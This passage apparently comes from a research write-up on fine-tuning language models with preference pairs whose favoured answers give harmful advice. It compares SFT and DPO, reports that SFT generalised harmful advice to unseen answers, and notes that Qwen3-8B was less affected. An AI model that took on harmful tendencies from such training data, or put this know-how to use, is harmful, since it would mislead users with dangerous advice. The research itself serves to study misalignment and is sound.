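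The SFT result is unexpectedly large, given how little fine-tuning on preferred responses had helped in 2024. A likely reason is that the favoured answers all clearly gave harmful advice, so the model could learn to make such advice more probable in general, including in answers it had never seen. Ordinary preference pairs often contain two reasonable responses that differ in subtler ways, so imitating one of them teaches the model much less about how to rank them. The effect also depends on the model. In the same experiment with Qwen3-8B, neither SFT nor DPO made the harmful answer the more probable one in more than 49% of pairs in any subject.
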